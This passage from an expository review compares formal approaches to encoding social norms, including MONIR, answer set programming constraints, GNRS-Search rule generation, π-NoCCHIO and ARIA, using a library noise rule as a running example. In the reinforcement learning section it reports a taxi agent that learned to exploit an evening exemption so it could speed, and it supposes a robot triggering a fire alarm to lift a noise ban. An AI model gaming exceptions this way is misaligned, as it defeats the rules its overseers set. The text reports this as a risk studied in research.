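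Evidence can also conflict, as when a noise meter registers loud talking and a librarian reports that the room was quiet. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) presents a format called MONIR that stores evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it. Each fact then has one of four values: evidence for it only, evidence against it only, both, or neither. MONIR is designed for technical standards. Engineers often have to check compliance with these before final testing, when documents are incomplete and simulations may disagree with experts.

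Applying MONIR's definitions to the library rule gives the results below, if this is the only rule and the room is certainly a library.

| Is she a visitor? | Is she talking loudly? | State of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Violated | Noncompliant |
| Unknown | Yes | Pending | Undetermined |
| Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Yes | Conflicting evidence | Fulfilled and violated | Noncompliant and conflicted |
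| Conflicting evidence | Yes | Contested and violated | Noncompliant and conflicted |

A system with only "true" and "false" would have to assign one of them in the last two rows. MONIR keeps the conflict visible, so a person can check the meter.

Exceptions are harder to handle. Suppose the library adds a rule that lifts the ban in an emergency. Under Yang and colleagues' reference policy for reporting, an exemption counts as unresolved until there is evidence about its condition. Every verdict will therefore include "undetermined" until there is evidence for or against an emergency, even for a visitor who is plainly shouting. An engineer checking a braking system can settle each open exemption in turn, but an everyday norm has too many possible exceptions to settle this way.

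Yang and colleagues prove that reaching a verdict is fast when the evidence is fixed. It is harder to determine whether the verdict would be "compliant" however the unknown facts turn out, because n such facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations and no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

### Turning "unexpected" into a ban

NormBank uses "unexpected" for both forbidden and rare behaviour, so the programmer has to decide which is meant here. If it is a prohibition, the formula is:

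F(talk loudly | library ∧ visitor)

Gupta and colleagues turn prohibitions into constraints, which make the solver reject any set of conclusions that breaks them. Their translation of the library rule would be:

`:- not -talk_loudly, library, visitor.`

This is stricter than the formula looks. It rejects every case in which a visitor is in the library and the program can't prove that she is *not* talking loudly, so a broken microphone is enough. A simpler constraint rejects only the cases in which the program knows that she is:

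`:- talk_loudly, library, visitor.`

The strict version suits a robot planning its own behaviour, since the robot can decide whether to talk loudly, while the simpler version suits a monitor that assesses other people's behaviour from incomplete data.

A solver that rejects every violation has no cases left to reason about once someone breaks a rule. Gupta and colleagues therefore switch an obligation off after someone violates it. They apply this to Chisholm's story of Jones, who ought to help his neighbours and, if he goes, to tell them he is coming, but who stays at home. Their constraints allow only two cases, one where Jones goes and tells the neighbours and one where he does neither. Since he stays at home, only the second case remains, which avoids the contradiction that arises in standard deontic logic.

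The drawback of this solution is that, in the short version, the obligation to go rejects only cases in which the program does not establish whether Jones went. An obligation to stay at home, written in the same way, would reject the same cases, so the constraint no longer favours going. A longer version fixes this by adding a marker, "ignore_obligation", to the program's output when Jones stays at home. A library monitor would need a similar marker because it has to detect violations.

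A prohibition may also be too strong for bad manners. MONIR has five labels: obligation, prohibition, permission, recommendation, and recommendation against. The reference policy treats a permission and a prohibition of the same act as a hard conflict, but gives only a warning if one rule permits talking and another recommends against it. MONIR can therefore record that someone may run a blender at dawn but shouldn't. However, it tracks violations only for obligations and prohibitions, so it would not report rude behavior that a rule only recommends against.

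### Adding exceptions

In the longest example from Gupta and colleagues, John has borrowed Smith's car and must return it, by noon and with as much charge in the battery as when he took it. Each of these three obligations has its own exceptions. John is excused from returning the car if it is wrecked, from meeting the deadline if he is ill, and from recharging the battery if he can't afford to or if it needs replacing anyway. Readers can run the example themselves, but it is a demonstration rather than an experiment.

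Because each constraint has a name, a programmer can add an excuse without editing the original rule. The same method works for the library:

`excused :- talk_loudly, library, visitor, not excused.`

`excused :- emergency.`

The first line rejects loud talking by visitors unless they are proved to be excused, and the second makes an emergency an excuse. One more line could allow a children's story hour. NormBank would store the story hour as another row, labelled "okay", with nothing to connect it to the ban. A program could connect the two by giving priority to the row with more conditions.

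Olson and colleagues' rules for settling conflicts would not do this, because they compare how specific the behaviours are and ignore how specific the conditions are. Sharing prescriptions is a narrower behaviour than sharing medical records, so their system can treat the first as an exception to the second. In the library, the ban and the emergency permission concern the same behaviour, talking loudly. When two norms have equally broad behaviours and both apply, the later one takes precedence. If someone had loaded the permission first, the ban would hold even during a fire. NormBank's rows have no dates, so their order in the file would determine which norm holds. A programmer could narrow the permitted behaviour to "talk loudly to warn of a fire", but the permission would still have to come after the ban, because a later, broader ban cancels an earlier permission.

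Olson and colleagues tested their rules with SocialBot, an assistant that answers questions about people's tastes while respecting their privacy instructions. In one dialogue, a user named Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because the prohibition takes precedence wherever the two instructions overlap. SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in the theory.

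This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that people would want those rules, because the researchers supplied the correct answers. A real user in Plato's place might have meant that Socrates could hear about the juice. The dialogues also involve only one action, sharing a preference, and the system can't weigh one person's norms against another's. It uses norms only to block plans, so even "You must share my likes" merely permits SocialBot to share them when somebody asks.

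### Rules that need evidence

To enforce its ban, the library also needs a way to establish that somebody broke it and a procedure for what happens next. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* includes both in its GNRS-Search method, which divides a rule into five slots. The middle column below shows the slots filled in for the library.

| Slot | Library example | In the NormBank record? |
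|---|---|---|
| Scope | Visitors in the reading room | Mostly, as the setting and role |
| Trigger | Sound stays above 65 decibels for ten seconds | No |
| Norm | Visitors must not talk loudly | Yes, if "unexpected" means forbidden |
| Evidence | The noise meter's log | No |
| Procedure | A librarian checks the log and gives a warning | No |

The paper's motivating example is an attendance rule for a restaurant. A language model asked to write one may produce a fluent policy that relies on a tracking system the restaurant doesn't have, or on staff testimony that nobody records. GNRS-Search chooses the contents of all five slots before it writes any prose. It collects about 50 candidate fragments for each goal from templates, a description of the setting, the available records and a language model. It then makes 200 attempts to improve the combination, for example by replacing one slot or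 by changing the trigger and the evidence together. It accepts any change that raises an internal score and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck:

P(accept) = min(1, exp((new score − old score) / 0.08))

A change that lowers the score by 0.08 has a 37% chance of acceptance. Finally, the program turns the chosen slots into a sentence and polishes it, rejecting any rewording that drops an essential part.

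The benchmark has 116 goals set in places such as restaurants, farms and public squares. The researchers used 16 goals for tuning, 88 for the main test and 12 for a separate test in an unfamiliar kind of scene. GPT-5.1 graded the rules on five qualities, and the table shows the scores as percentages.

| Method | Specific | Executable | Fluent | Readable | Faithful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
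| Direct request to a model | 60.4 | 61.7 | 83.1 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Output format only | 72.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 68.4 | 59.3 |
| Slots without search | 74.0 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 67.0 | 63.7 |
| GNRS-Search | 80.2 | 73.3 | 92.5 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 81.0 |

Enforcing an output format without checking the content scored lower on average than asking for a rule directly, with most of the loss in style. The format made rules more specific and more faithful to the goal, but harder to execute and much less pleasant to read. GNRS-Search improved on a direct request mainly in content. Its lead over the version without search was largest in fluency and readability. Choosing better slots has no obvious way to improve these, so the final polishing may explain part of that lead.

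A further experiment tested whether the contents of the slots mattered by replacing the candidates for one slot at a time with candidates from other goals. Replacing the norm candidates lowered the average score from 49.65 to 44.98, while replacing the evidence candidates lowered it only to 48.47. These drops show that structure, and not only good wording, contributed to the scores. But a rule whose central duty comes from the wrong goal should arguably lose much more than a tenth of its score. The small effect of replacing the evidence is also surprising in a project about unavailable evidence. The researchers suggest that several kinds of evidence can often support the same rule.

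A separate pass-or-fail check measures whether the available data supports the chosen slots. GNRS-Search passed 51.1% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used no fragments from a language model. Human annotators judged a higher share of GNRS-Search's rules executable, 75.0% in a sample of 48 tasks.

The headline improvement, from 68.8% to 81.0%, also depends on the model that wrote the rules, GPT-4o mini. When GPT-5.1 wrote them, a direct request scored 84.1% for quality and GNRS-Search scored 81.5%. GNRS-Search still led on a combined score that gives one-fifth of the weight to the pass-or-fail check, which direct requests never passed. For stronger models, which already write well, the case for searching over slots depends on whether the rules can be enforced.

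The researchers also tested GNRS-Search on 53 tasks from 15 real policy documents, where it scored 93.4% for quality. The other published figures imply that a direct request scored about 87%. Each task came with a card that already listed the trigger, the required conduct and the evidence, which removed much of the difficulty.

These are rules for workplaces and other institutions, not everyday norms. Most of the 53 tasks come from codes of conduct and governance documents for software projects and online communities, and four come from a company handbook. Institutions keep logs and have people who enforce their rules. Hardly anyone logs blender use at home, and a housemate who objects to it usually just complains, so for most everyday norms the last two slots would be empty or invented.

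### Penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Alcaraz argues against teaching the agent a norm by subtracting a penalty for each violation, because a large enough reward can always make the violation worthwhile. In the thesis's example, a taxi has to collect a customer standing near a parking space, on a road where stopping is forbidden.

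| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

With a penalty of 30, stopping is worth 70, so the taxi stops and breaks the rule. Raising the penalty to 50 reduces the value of stopping to 50, and the taxi instead drives on to the parking space at 50 km/h. If the reward for stopping then rose to 150, the taxi would break the rule again. The thesis's system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps separate estimates of reward and violations. It first discards every action that involves more violations than necessary, then chooses the most rewarding of the rest, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h whatever the reward for stopping.

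This may be too strict for minor norms, so Alcaraz also tests a version with a tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first action, and an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 takes the second. In one test, an agent allowed a single violation took a shortcut across a pavement.

π-NoCCHIO decides whether a norm applies by comparing arguments from different parties, such as the taxi company and the police. The ban on stopping has an exception for taxis, but a parking space nearby defeats the exception, so the ban stands. In the library, an emergency would defeat the ban on loud talking, and the fact that it was only a drill would defeat the emergency. Each argument needs a link to the argument it defeats, which NormBank's rows don't have.

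Alcaraz tested the system on a grid of 100 squares with three norms. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a rule. In another version, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, and taxis running late in the evening were exempt from the speed limit. The taxi learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger so it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and it is a risk for any system that learns to work with exceptions. For example, a library robot rewarded for getting visitors' attention might learn to set off the fire alarm, because an emergency lifts the ban on noise.

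### What an annotated corpus could supply

Writing these arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm called ARIA to learn them from examples. ARIA takes a table of cases with a yes-or-no label and searches for a set of arguments that predicts the label, preferring fewer mistakes and then fewer links. On six standard datasets, including medical diagnoses and votes in Congress, its average accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a standard classifier, but its lead came from one heart-disease dataset. On the other five, ARIA was only about two points behind, and it produces a result that people can read.

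NormBank could supply the norms that ARIA must be given in advance, and its rows look like the cases ARIA learns from. The conditions would be the columns, and "taboo" or "not taboo" would be the label. But NormBank has only about 11 norms for each behaviour in each setting, while the smallest of the six datasets has 150 cases. Each row also has only two or three of roughly a thousand conditions filled in. One version of ARIA treats the absence of a condition as an argument, so it would treat every blank as "false". If annotators rarely mentioned holidays, it could infer that loud talking is forbidden because it isn't a holiday. A more suitable corpus would have perhaps 200 library cases, each with answers to the same ten questions about who was present and what was happening.

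The Moral Integrity Corpus could also supply the seriousness of each violation. Alcaraz allows norms to have weights, so several minor violations can outweigh one major violation. If the corpus's severity grades were used as weights, an agent would treat six invented facts (grade 1 each) as worse than a murder (grade 5). The system can also rank norms instead of adding weights, which would avoid this result. But the ranking would still depend on the severity grades, and annotators agreed little about those.
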